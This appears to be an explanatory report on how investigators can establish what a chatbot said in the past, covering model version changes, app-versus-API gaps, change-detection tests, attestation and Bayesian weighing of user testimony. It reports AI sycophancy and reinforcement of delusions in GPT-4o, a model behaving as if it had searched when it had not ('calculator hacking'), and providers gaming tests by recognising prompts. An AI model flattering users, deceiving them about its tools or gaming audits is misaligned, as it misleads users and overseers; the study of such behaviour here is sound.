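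Filters leave even less of a public trace. A refusal could come from the model or from a filter, and companies seldom publish when they adjust their filters. In late December 2025, reports said that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI then deployed to fix the problem. If Grok refused similar requests a month later, an outsider could not tell whether xAI had changed the model or only blocked its output. Testing this by trying to produce such images would also have been illegal in many countries.

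During a staged rollout, two users can have different configurations on the same day. Ristea and Mavroudis also mention A/B tests, in which a company compares versions on different groups of users, and rules that vary by country or account. A release note may give the date when a rollout started, but only the company's records can show which group a particular user was in.

Outsiders sometimes find hints about features in an app's code. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Web* (2026) logs the switches that turn features of Grok's website on and off. Its entry for 12 July 2026 records 177 switches, none changed, and new labels for modes called Expert, Fast and Heavy, with a guess at their purpose. A log like this can show that a feature was in preparation by a certain date, but not which users had it.

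If the investigator knows roughly how far a rollout had got, she can still work out what it implies. Suppose that on 3 March 30% of users had a new configuration that warned about the medicines in 70% of answers, while the old one warned in 90%. The chance that a random user saw a warning was

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84

The user remembers a reassurance with no warning. If she is right, the probability that she had the new configuration rises from 30% to

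(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.56

Her memory thus says something about which configuration she had, but nowhere near enough to settle it.

### The chat app compared with the API

Most researchers test models through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked whether the results of such tests match what people see in the app. They compared GPT‑4o and GPT‑5 in ChatGPT with the API aliases chatgpt‑4o‑latest and gpt‑5‑chat‑latest, which OpenAI offered so that developers could use the models from the app. OpenAI's documentation described gpt‑5‑chat‑latest as pointing to the snapshot "currently used in ChatGPT".

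The 14 opening messages came from SpiralBench, an existing test of how chatbots respond to delusional thinking. Five suggested mania or psychosis, five were about conspiracies, and four were open-ended, including one about whether the chatbot was conscious. Each message started a 20-turn conversation with each model by each route, which gave 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusion. Research assistants copied the messages into the app by hand and used temporary chats so that earlier conversations would not affect later ones.

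Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushback, de-escalation, changing the subject and referring the user to help). They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several. If *s*ₜ is the total strength in turn *t*, the score for a conversation is

(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₂₀) / 20

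These are the averages over 14 conversations, with standard errors in brackets:

| Behaviour | GPT‑4o, app | GPT‑4o, API | GPT‑5, app | GPT‑5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 7.40 (1.33) | 12.70 (1.48) | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.95 (0.65) |
| All helpful | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.29 (0.07) | 3.22 (0.66) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| Referring the user to help | 0.81 (0.37) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.85 (0.27) | 1.50 (0.44) |

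GPT‑4o behaved much worse through the API, with a difference in harmful behaviour of 5.30. Treating the two sets of conversations as independent gives a standard error of √(1.48² + 1.33²) ≈ 1.99 and a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 9.2. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but its size is very uncertain. For GPT‑5 the difference was only 0.31 in the opposite direction, with an interval from about −1.2 to 1.8, which is compatible with no difference.

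The two assistants who graded the replies agreed only moderately. The correlation between their scores for individual replies was 0.41 across the eight behaviours and 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. It was 0.68 for referrals to help but only 0.09 for harmful advice, so the separate figures for harmful advice deserve little weight. GPT‑5 also graded the replies, and each assistant agreed with it more than with the other. The main results were the same whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used.

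An investigator who tested GPT‑4o only through the API would have concluded that it almost never suggested professional help. That could be unfair to OpenAI in a dispute about a conversation in the app, where such suggestions were about 40 times as strong on this measure. GPT‑4o's harmful behaviour differed most between the app and the API early in the conversations, and the gap had closed after about turn 15. In one app conversation, an assistant noted that GPT‑4o recommended professional help during the first five turns but began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh, a change that a test of the opening message alone would have missed.

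Kirgis and colleagues could not see what caused the gap. They list differences in training, system prompts, tools, compression of the weights and safety filters as possibilities. The temporary chats make memory an unlikely cause. Routing is a good candidate for GPT‑4o, because OpenAI had announced that it might send sensitive conversations in the app to GPT‑5 or a reasoning model, and there was no sign that this happened in the API. It would also explain why GPT‑4o in the app scored between GPT‑4o in the API and GPT‑5. But if the rerouted replies resembled those of GPT‑5 in the app, routing would have had to affect about half of all replies to explain the whole gap in harmful behaviour:

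(12.70 − 7.40) / (12.70 − 2.26) ≈ 0.51

Smaller differences could also have grown during a conversation, since Kimi K2 based each message on the reply before it. A slightly more flattering first answer might have made the user more excited, which might then have led to more flattery.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API tests from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's original results from mid-August, using the same 14 opening messages and GPT‑5's grades. GPT‑4o's scores were roughly the same in both. For gpt‑5‑chat‑latest, harmful behaviour was about ten times as strong as helpful behaviour in August, but in October helpful behaviour was clearly stronger. They treat this as evidence that the model had changed under the same name, which is quite possible because the name was an alias.

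The tests may also have differed. SpiralBench had used each provider's own API, while the October tests went through the intermediary OpenRouter, which does not always pass settings on faithfully. The later study also graded eight behaviours, rather than SpiralBench's original nine. GPT‑4o's steady scores make a general fault in the October set-up less likely, since that would probably have affected both models, but they don't rule out a problem specific to GPT‑5. Oddly, SpiralBench's summer results had described GPT‑5 as much less sycophantic than GPT‑4o and more likely to push back. This may be because GPT‑4o was far worse, or because the description referred to a different version of GPT‑5.

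The size of the reversal is also uncertain. The human graders scored helpful behaviour in the October tests at only 2.6 times harmful behaviour (5.05 against 1.95), and they never graded the August conversations. Grading those too would have shown how much of the reversal came from the automatic grader. Rerunning SpiralBench's original code in October alongside the new tests would have shown how much came from the change of set-up.

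## Tests of whether today's system is the one that answered

A two-sample test puts the same questions to the system in the same way on two dates, then checks whether random sampling alone could explain the difference in answers. This is a cleaner comparison than the one Kirgis and colleagues made between August and October.

Let *P* be the output distribution in March and *Q* the one in June. The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q*. Suppose someone had asked the medicine question ten times in March and got nine warnings, and the investigator asks it ten times in June and gets four. If *P* = *Q*, the dates on the 20 answers are arbitrary labels, so she can shuffle them and see how often a gap at least this large appears. It appears in 5.7% of the possible arrangements, and this percentage is the p-value. By the usual 5% standard she can't conclude that the system changed, even though the share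 of warnings fell from 90% to 40%. With three warnings in June instead of four, the p-value would be 2.0%.

Most of the published methods use this shuffling procedure, a permutation test, and differ mainly in what they compare.

### Comparing whole answers

Counting warnings ignores everything else in the texts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the texts directly, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

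MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two answers drawn from *P*, *q* and *q*′ are two drawn from *Q*, E stands for an average, and *k* measures how similar two answers are. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel. Of the similarity measures Gao and colleagues tried, the number of positions at which two answers have the same token needed the fewest samples.

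Suppose the only possible answers are "generally safe together" and "not safe together", and each word is one token. Identical answers match in three positions and different ones in two. If the first answer has probability 80% in March and 50% in June, the average similarity is 2.68 within March, 2.5 within June and 2.5 between them, so the distance is

2.68 + 2.5 − 2 × 2.5 = 0.18

This measure compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. One system might answer "yes, safe" half the time and "no, unsafe" the other half, while another answers "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe" equally often. Both systems then have the same mix of words at each position, so the distance between them is zero.

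Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open-weight models, using 25 prompts that each asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage. With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4% for compressed models and models with a hidden statistical watermark in their word choices. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

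Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that the output of 11 differed from that of the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama‑3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT‑3.5 Turbo was. Because Meta's weights are public, the researchers could generate reference answers at any time. An investigator can't do this for ChatGPT, because its weights aren't public.

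### Two cheaper tests

Each audit cost less than a dollar, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that repeating such a test every hour for a year would cost about $146 per model at GPT‑4.1's prices. The paper's method would cost about 14 cents on the same schedule. It sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. It records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some APIs return on request, and doesn't use the model's choice of token.

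These numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests because of rounding, so the method averages them over several requests. If *a*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in the earlier set, *b*ᵢ the average in the later set, and *n* the number of tokens seen, the test statistic is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

A permutation test then gives the p-value. One token is usually enough because changes such as fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) tend to alter all of a model's weights, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated prompts. In trials on small open-weight models, the method could detect fine-tuning on a single example.

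Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 model services from ten providers hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. None were in OpenAI's 19 services. The researchers had no confirmed list of changes to check their results against. When they asked four providers about changes they had suspected earlier, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

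To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was far above its usual level for that service. A difference of 1.0 in log probability corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so the live monitoring probably missed many changes that the method could detect in the laboratory. It flagged no changes at OpenAI, but it may have missed some there too. The method also requires an API that returns log probabilities, as 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter did. It can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a preference for shorter answers.

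*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a test that needs only the text of the replies. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more next tokens tie for the highest score. If two tokens are tied, they appear equally often at any temperature. Suppose a tiny update moves their scores 0.01 apart. The ratio between their probabilities is then exp(0.01 / *T*), where *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 the ratio is about 1.01, which is too small a difference to notice. At *T* = 0.001 it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and one of the tokens almost never appears.

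Exact ties should almost never happen, but limited precision and rounding noise make them fairly common. The method finds and uses them as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produce more than one first token.
2. Send each of the five another 50 times and save the results as a reference.
3. Later, send each one three times and compare the mix of first tokens with the reference.

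Three samples from one prompt are not enough to show that the model has changed. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will produce the same one three times in a row with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25. The probability that this happens by chance on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services with B3IT for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the service had been steady for at least four days beforehand and the difference lasted at least four days. GPT‑4o's sycophantic update of April 2025 might not have lasted long enough to count. One of the eight changes matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

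Border inputs differ from model to model, so someone has to find them while the old model is still running. An investigator who starts in June can't work out which prompts were on the border in March.

### Fingerprints and calibrated measurements

Stability Monitor, a system described by Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoids this problem by using the same prompts for every model. It makes 800 short requests and converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings together form a behavioural fingerprint. For each prompt, the system compares old embeddings *X* with new ones *Y* by their energy distance:

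2E‖*X* − *Y*‖ − E‖*X* − *X*′‖ − E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖

This resembles the earlier formula but uses distances instead of similarities. The system adds up the results for all prompts and calculates a p-value by shuffling. It also accumulates evidence across fingerprints, so a change too small to detect in one comparison can eventually trigger an alarm.

Leshin and colleagues changed a test model in five ways and detected four of the changes with the next fingerprint, including compression from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. The fifth, a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect, which would take three days at one fingerprint every four hours. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the distance measure from *Model Equality Testing* to AI agents, comparing which tools they choose instead of what they write.

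These methods detect that something has changed, while *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how much a particular behaviour has changed and how large a change the measurement could have missed. Kaplan first compared pairs of samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. On questions about whether a model would seek extra resources or power for itself, 2 of 40 such comparisons showed a significant difference, the number expected at the 5% threshold. He then defined the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the size of change that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, and halving this minimum takes four times as many questions.

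| Method | What someone must save beforehand | Smallest changes in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts | usually detected 8-bit and 4-bit compression; weak on 32-bit to 16-bit |
| Log Probability Tracking | log probabilities for one token, several times | fine-tuning on one example |
| B3IT | border inputs, with 50 replies to each | fine-tuning on one example |
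| Stability Monitor | 800 short replies | temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 fingerprints |
| Kaplan's method | two answers to each of 180 questions | about 3 percentage points at best, 6.5 to 11 for less consistent models |

The figures in the last row come from questions about self-interest. On a smaller set of harmful requests, Kaplan could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points in the model's refusal rate.

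### From a detected change to the disputed answer

All of these tests need answers from before the change, or a copy of the old model that can still produce them. In the medicine case, nobody saved any answers. A public monitoring service may have data from March, but such services query APIs, so their data would not show what happened in the ChatGPT app. If the pharmacy had logged complete requests, the investigator could resend them to today's system and compare the new answers with the old ones, even if each customer had asked only once.

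A detected change may have nothing to do with the disputed behaviour. At one service that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens. When Stability Monitor flagged the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Neither event gives much reason to think that medical advice changed. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure was only moderately related to differences in programming accuracy (*R*² = 0.39).

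A test that finds nothing can mislead just as easily. Suppose the system gave 18 warnings in 20 answers on both dates. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 20) ≈ 0.095, and the 90% interval runs from about −16 to +16 points. The warning rate could have fallen from 90% to 74%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70%, the investigator would need

*n* = (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) × (2.8 / 0.2)² ≈ 59

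answers from each date.

The settings used in the test can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5‑9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. The model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned first, but the same weights gave harmful answers to 42% with reasoning switched off. An investigator who tested only with reasoning on would have found almost nothing wrong, even if users with it off had received dangerous advice. The gap may be smaller after an ordinary update, because this was a deliberate change to a small model, but it is a good reason to test with the same reasoning setting the user had.

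A provider could hide a change by recognising the test prompts and keeping its answers to them the same. Ristea and Mavroudis note that no test based on prompts can detect a change if the provider has prepared for the exact prompts used.

### Scoring a claimed transcript

Sometimes the user does have a transcript, and the company disputes that its chatbot wrote it. If the old weights still exist, the investigator can feed the claimed answer into them and calculate how probable each token was:

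*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(token *i* | input, earlier tokens)

This is the log-perplexity, where *N* is the number of tokens. A low value means the text was predictable to the model. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, compare it with the average expected for the model's own writing. They prove that the probabilities of accepting a text from elsewhere and of rejecting a genuine one both shrink exponentially as the text gets longer.

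The investigator needs the full input as well as the weights for this calculation. If the chatbot's memory recorded the user's kidney condition and the investigator leaves it out, a warning about kidneys that the chatbot did give may look improbable.

The guarantee also doesn't cover good forgeries, because it applies only to sources whose writing is distinguishable from the model's. Suppose the user has a genuine answer of 300 tokens and changes "generally" (probability 0.8) to "not" (0.2). This adds log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 to the sum, and less than 0.005 to the average. The rest of the answer might fit badly with the new word and reveal the change. But she could avoid that by asking the same model repeatedly until it wrote what she wanted. If it reassures users one time in ten, she would need ten attempts on average. The resulting text would be the model's work and would pass any test of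 its probability, but it would not be the answer she read in March. The company could produce a convincing warning in the same way.

Asking the model whether it wrote the text is not a reliable test. In an example from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro confidently claimed credit for successful programming that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done.

A saved random seed makes forgery much harder. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that many systems sample by adding random noise to each token's score and picking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so someone with the seed and the weights can recalculate the totals. Suppose "safe", "risky" and "dangerous" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and at *T* = 1 the seed adds 0.3, 1.1 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3, 2.1 and 0.5, so the model should have written "safe". If the transcript has "risky",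 its total is 0.2 below the highest, which an unusually large rounding difference might explain. If it has "dangerous", the gap is 1.8, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models and found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the seed was right. For two of the models, they could reliably recognise a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens, about the length of one chatbot answer. Smaller deviations took thousands of tokens to detect. By contrast, they could fool a test based on average probability alone by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model. Their method requires knowing the exact sampling procedure, and they did not test it with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a smaller model drafts tokens for the larger one to check. The seed also has to come from a record that neither side could choose afterwards.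 Otherwise, a forger could try seeds until one produced the desired answer.

Better records could remove the need to allow for rounding differences. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reran open-weight models on ordinary serving software and got results identical to the last bit, provided the model of graphics processor, software versions, number format, division of work between processors and batch size were the same. This failed only for some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of these details are fixed for a whole deployment, but batch size varies, and recording it takes one extra integer for each step of the calculation. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced a small model's results on an ordinary processor by imitating several kinds of graphics processor, so an investigator might not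 need the original hardware.

### Hashes, attestation and proofs

If the March answer had come with a reliable identifier of its configuration, the investigator could compare that identifier with the June one. A content hash, like the labels Replicate gives its deployments, can serve as this identifier. Ristea and Mavroudis compare it with Git, which programmers use to track versions of code. A Git branch moves to newer versions, much like a model alias. A tag is supposed to stay fixed, but someone can move it, while a commit's hash depends on its contents.

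Computing a hash takes little computation, but keeping the old deployment takes more resources, and without it the hash identifies a configuration that nobody can run. A hash also covers only the files used to compute it, which may not include web pages the chatbot retrieved or a filter on another server. Users also have to trust the host's claim that the hashed files produced their answer.

Hardware attestation reduces the need for that trust. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that shields its contents even from the machine's operator. The provider commits to the weights and configuration at the start, and a key tied to the hardware signs each answer. Anyone can then check which configuration produced the answer without seeing the weights.

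The provider still has to set the system up honestly, and the protection fails if the provider controls the whole attestation process. Users also depend on the chip maker. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the protection reduces performance by about 20% on Nvidia's H100 processors. It also notes that only certain Nvidia processors support the protection, so companies that use other chips, such as Google's, would need an expensive redesign.

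Cryptographic proofs do not rely on special hardware, but they are slow. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), running the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 once with a proof took about 13.9 hours, although checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. A company might accept that delay for one answer in a major lawsuit, but not for every chat.

Guo and colleagues reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of answers. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, and auditors send requests that look like ordinary users' questions. Suppose the provider substitutes a cheaper model for 10% of requests and a check exposes only 1% of those substitutions. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it is

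log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

That number is tiny for a service with billions of requests, and the system slowed the prototype by only about 1%. But the method assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least a tenth of requests, so a provider could pass the audit even if a rare fault had sent this user's question to the wrong model.

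## From repeated questioning to the probability of a past answer

An investigator who has no saved answers from March and no signed record can still ask the June chatbot the user's question many times. She then has to use the results to estimate the probability that the user read, on 3 March, that the two medicines were safe to take together. All the numbers about the medicine case in this section are invented.

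### Estimating how often the answer appears

She first decides what counts as a bad answer, which here means one that calls the combination safe and gives no warning. She asks the question 300 times in new chats and gets six bad answers, a rate of 2%. Another 300 attempts would probably give a slightly different count, so she needs an interval. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, writes out a good one, the Wilson interval:

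[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√((*r*(1 − *r*) + *z*²/4*n*) / *n*)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of answers, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With six bad answers in 300, the interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%.

The more familiar formula, *r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), gives 0.4% to 3.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried it on simulated tests where they knew the true rate. With 100 answers per test, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for small samples. If none of the 300 answers is bad, the familiar formula gives an interval with no width, as if the investigator had proved that the chatbot never gives a bad answer.

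To find out what zero bad answers really allow, she can look for the rate at which 300 good answers in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n*. Drug-safety researchers use it when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no events does not show that a treatment never causes them. If 20,000 people asked the chatbot about these medicines, a 1% rate would mean about 200 bad answers.

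Failing to reproduce an answer is therefore weak evidence against the person who reported it. Suppose one in 1,000 answers is bad. There would be about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that all 300 test answers were good, yet around 20 of the 20,000 users would have read a bad one. An engineer who gives up after ten good answers has learned even less, because that would happen 82% of the time even if 2% of answers were bad. At that 2% rate, however, 300 good answers in a row would occur only about once in 400 such tests, so the investigator could be fairly sure that the June rate was lower.

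### Adding the user's account

The 2% applies to anyone who asks the question. This user also says that she got a bad answer, and Bayes' rule combines the two pieces of evidence:

odds = *p* × P(report if seen) / [(1 − *p*) × P(report if not seen)]

Suppose 2% of answers are bad, half of the people who read a bad answer later report it, and one in 1,000 of those who read something else mistakenly report the same thing. The odds that a person who reports a bad answer did read one are then (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 10.2, or a probability of about 91%.

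The calculation is easier to follow with counts of people. Of 20,000 users, 400 read a bad answer and 200 of them report it. Of the other 19,600, about 20 (0.1%) report one by mistake, so about 200 of the 220 reports (91%) are true. If the rate of mistaken reports is 1% instead, there are 196 false reports, and the probability that a report is true falls to about 50%.

The next table uses the two ends of the Wilson interval as well as the 2% estimate, and keeps P(report if seen) at 0.5:

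| Mistaken reports | *p* = 0.9% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| 1% | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| 10% | 4% | 9% | 18% |

If the investigator asked the June chatbot another 10,000 times, she would know much better which column applies, but the row, which gives the rate of mistaken reports, matters more. The result favours the user in every column when that rate is 0.1% and goes against the user in every column when it is 10%. After the first few hundred questions, spending an afternoon checking the user's account is probably more useful than questioning the chatbot further.

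The result depends only on the ratio between the two reporting probabilities. Most people never complain about a chatbot, so a reporting probability of 0.5 may be far too high, but the result is the same if 1% of those who saw a bad answer report it and 0.002% of the others do.

The formula also shows why *p* should never be set to exactly zero, because then no testimony could raise the probability. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of bad answers and 1 to the total number of answers. For zero bad answers in 300, this gives 0.5/301, or about 0.17%. With a mistaken-report rate of 0.1%, the user's account would still have a 45% probability of being correct, even though nobody had reproduced the answer.

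### How far to trust a remembered answer

People forget most of a conversation, but what they volunteer is often right. In experiments reviewed by Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), people who recalled a recorded conversation minutes to weeks later reproduced at most about 20% of its ideas. In one experiment, only 7% of what they recalled was wrong. In another, 44% of the statements they attributed to the other person were wrong, mostly because they had read the information beforehand or inferred it themselves. The user could similarly attribute to the model something they read in a leaflet or on a website.

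These percentages measure errors among the things people recalled, whereas the mistaken-report rate in the formula is the share of people who read a different answer and later describe a bad one. Most of the experiments also used spoken conversation, and users may better remember a written answer that they could reread.

The risk of confusion could be higher with chatbots because users may mix up the chatbot's contributions with their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people produce ideas and sentences, some alone and some with a chatbot, and asked them a week later which were which. People who had used the chatbot were worse at this, especially when the idea came from one source and the sentence from the other, and they overestimated their own accuracy. Advice about medicines is less likely to feel like the user's own work, but she may have mixed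 it with her own reasoning.

How the investigator asks can matter a great deal. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 150 of 509 people who had talked to a chatbot (29.5%) said they had seen a label identifying it as AI, although the researchers had shown them none. A label is easy to misremember and the question suggested it, so false reports are probably much rarer when someone describes a striking answer unprompted. But if the investigator asked, "Did it tell you they were safe?" and users wrongly agreed 29.5% of the time, a "yes" would leave only a 6.5% probability that the model had said so, even if everyone who had seen that answer remembered it.

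She should therefore begin with an open question and write down the reply before she mentions any test results. The NSW Bar Association's *Conversational evidence* quotes principles under which a witness who remembers only the gist should give the gist, without turning it into direct speech. The same approach would stop a vague memory of reassurance from becoming an exact quotation. Waiting until June does not necessarily make the account less accurate, because Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin report that delay reduces how much people recall but seems to have little effect on the accuracy of what they choose to report.

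Dates are worth checking separately, because an error of about a week can point to the wrong version of a chatbot. John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified about President Nixon in 1973, was broadly right about a conversation on paying blackmail but dated it eight days too early.

The most doubtful part of the user's account is her claim that there was no warning. She may remember the reassurance accurately but have forgotten the sentence about kidneys. *Strategies for improving the quality of verbal patient and family education* describes a study in which patients retained about half of what health staff told them, and only about half of that correctly. The June tests show how common answers with both a reassurance and a warning are. Suppose 40% of answers say "generally safe, unless you have kidney problems", and 5% of the people who read this later report it without the condition.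 Then 2% of all users would mistakenly report no warning for this reason alone, while 1% would correctly report no warning, so the probability that her answer really had no warning would be one in three.

There is also evidence that people who report harm can be reliable. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chats from 19 people who believed a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and notes that interviews with many of them matched their logs. However, all 19 had logs and chose to share them, and someone whose story did not match would have had less reason to volunteer. General statements about habits are even weaker evidence. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), only 12 of 52 people correctly named what they most often used chatbots for.

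Records that don't depend on memory can help more than any of this. Suppose a pharmacy record shows that the user began taking the second medicine on 4 March. If 80% of people who read a reassurance would have started the medicine, and 20% of people who didn't read one, the record quadruples the odds that the user read one. With a mistaken-report rate of 1%, that probability rises from 50% to 80%. The investigator should use this factor of four with some care if the user then fell ill, because illness gives people a reason to look for something to blame.

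### When the answering version has gone

So far the June rate has stood in for the March rate. If the chatbot may have changed in between, the investigator can separate what she has tested from what she has not:

*p*(then) = *w* × *p*(old) + (1 − *w*) × *p*(new)

Here *w* is the probability that an old version, now unavailable, answered the user. Suppose *p*(new) is 2% and the release notes suggest that *w* = 0.8. She knows nothing about *p*(old), which could be anything from 0 to 1, so *p*(then) could be anything from 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4% to 0.8 + 0.004 = 80.4%.

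This is a very wide range, but the user's account can still be informative. With a mistaken-report rate of 0.1%, even the lowest value gives a probability of 67%. With a rate of 1%, the probability could be anywhere from 17% to more than 99%, so the calculation is of little use.

Statisticians apply the same reasoning to surveys in which some of the answers are wrong. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes how Horowitz and Manski worked out such bounds in 1995. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, points out that the formula is uninformative without an upper limit on the share of bad data. Here that limit is *w*. If the old version might have answered every request in March, *p*(then) could be anything from 0 to 100%.

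A preserved snapshot of the old version would narrow the range most. Suppose she asks it 300 times and gets 15 bad answers. Its rate is then about 5%, and

*p*(then) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 4.4%

If she takes the lowest and highest ends of the two Wilson intervals, the range is 2.6% to 7.3%. This range assumes that the snapshot behaves the same through the API as it did in the chat app. GPT‑4o behaved very differently through the two in 2025, which is a good reason to doubt that assumption without further evidence.

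Dated tests by other people could also help. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports scores for five chatbot configurations that were given the same prompts twice a day, in new temporary chats, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. If someone had asked about the two medicines twice a day throughout March and received no bad answers, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 3/62, or about 5%, on the rate of bad answers. This limit would apply directly to the March system, so she would not need to estimate *w*.

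However, this limit assumes that the rate stayed the same all month. If the March version was GPT‑5.3 Instant, only the 24 tests from 4 to 15 March would predate OpenAI's revision of it, and the limit would rise to about 12%. Other researchers may also have handled their data in a way that makes it unsuitable for this purpose. In the study of presidential actions, the researchers repeated a run whenever a chatbot refused to give a score, so the scores alone could not show how often it refused.

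Other users' logs have the advantage of coming from real conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected ChatGPT histories that 300 people had obtained from OpenAI and donated. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which used the same collection, these exports record when each message was created and which model the user had. If the investigator found 40 answers to the medicine question from early March and two were bad, she would estimate that 5% of answers were bad, with an interval from 1.4% to 16.5%. But 300 histories would be unlikely to contain 40 such answers, and people may be reluctant to donate chats about their health. The estimate also depends on the donors resembling the user in the ways that affect the answer.

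Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked how well rerunning conversations can recover the real rate of a behaviour. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools. After the model's release, the researchers compared these counts with counts from its replies to real users.

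The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst error for GPT‑5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the live system.

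These figures should make outside investigators cautious, because OpenAI had the right weights and about 1.3 million real conversations. If the 2% estimate in the medicine case were off by a factor of five in either direction, the March rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. With a mistaken-report rate of 0.1%, the probability that the user's account is correct would then be between 67% and 98%. The error in the medicine case may be smaller, because the misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues measured was much rarer than 2%.

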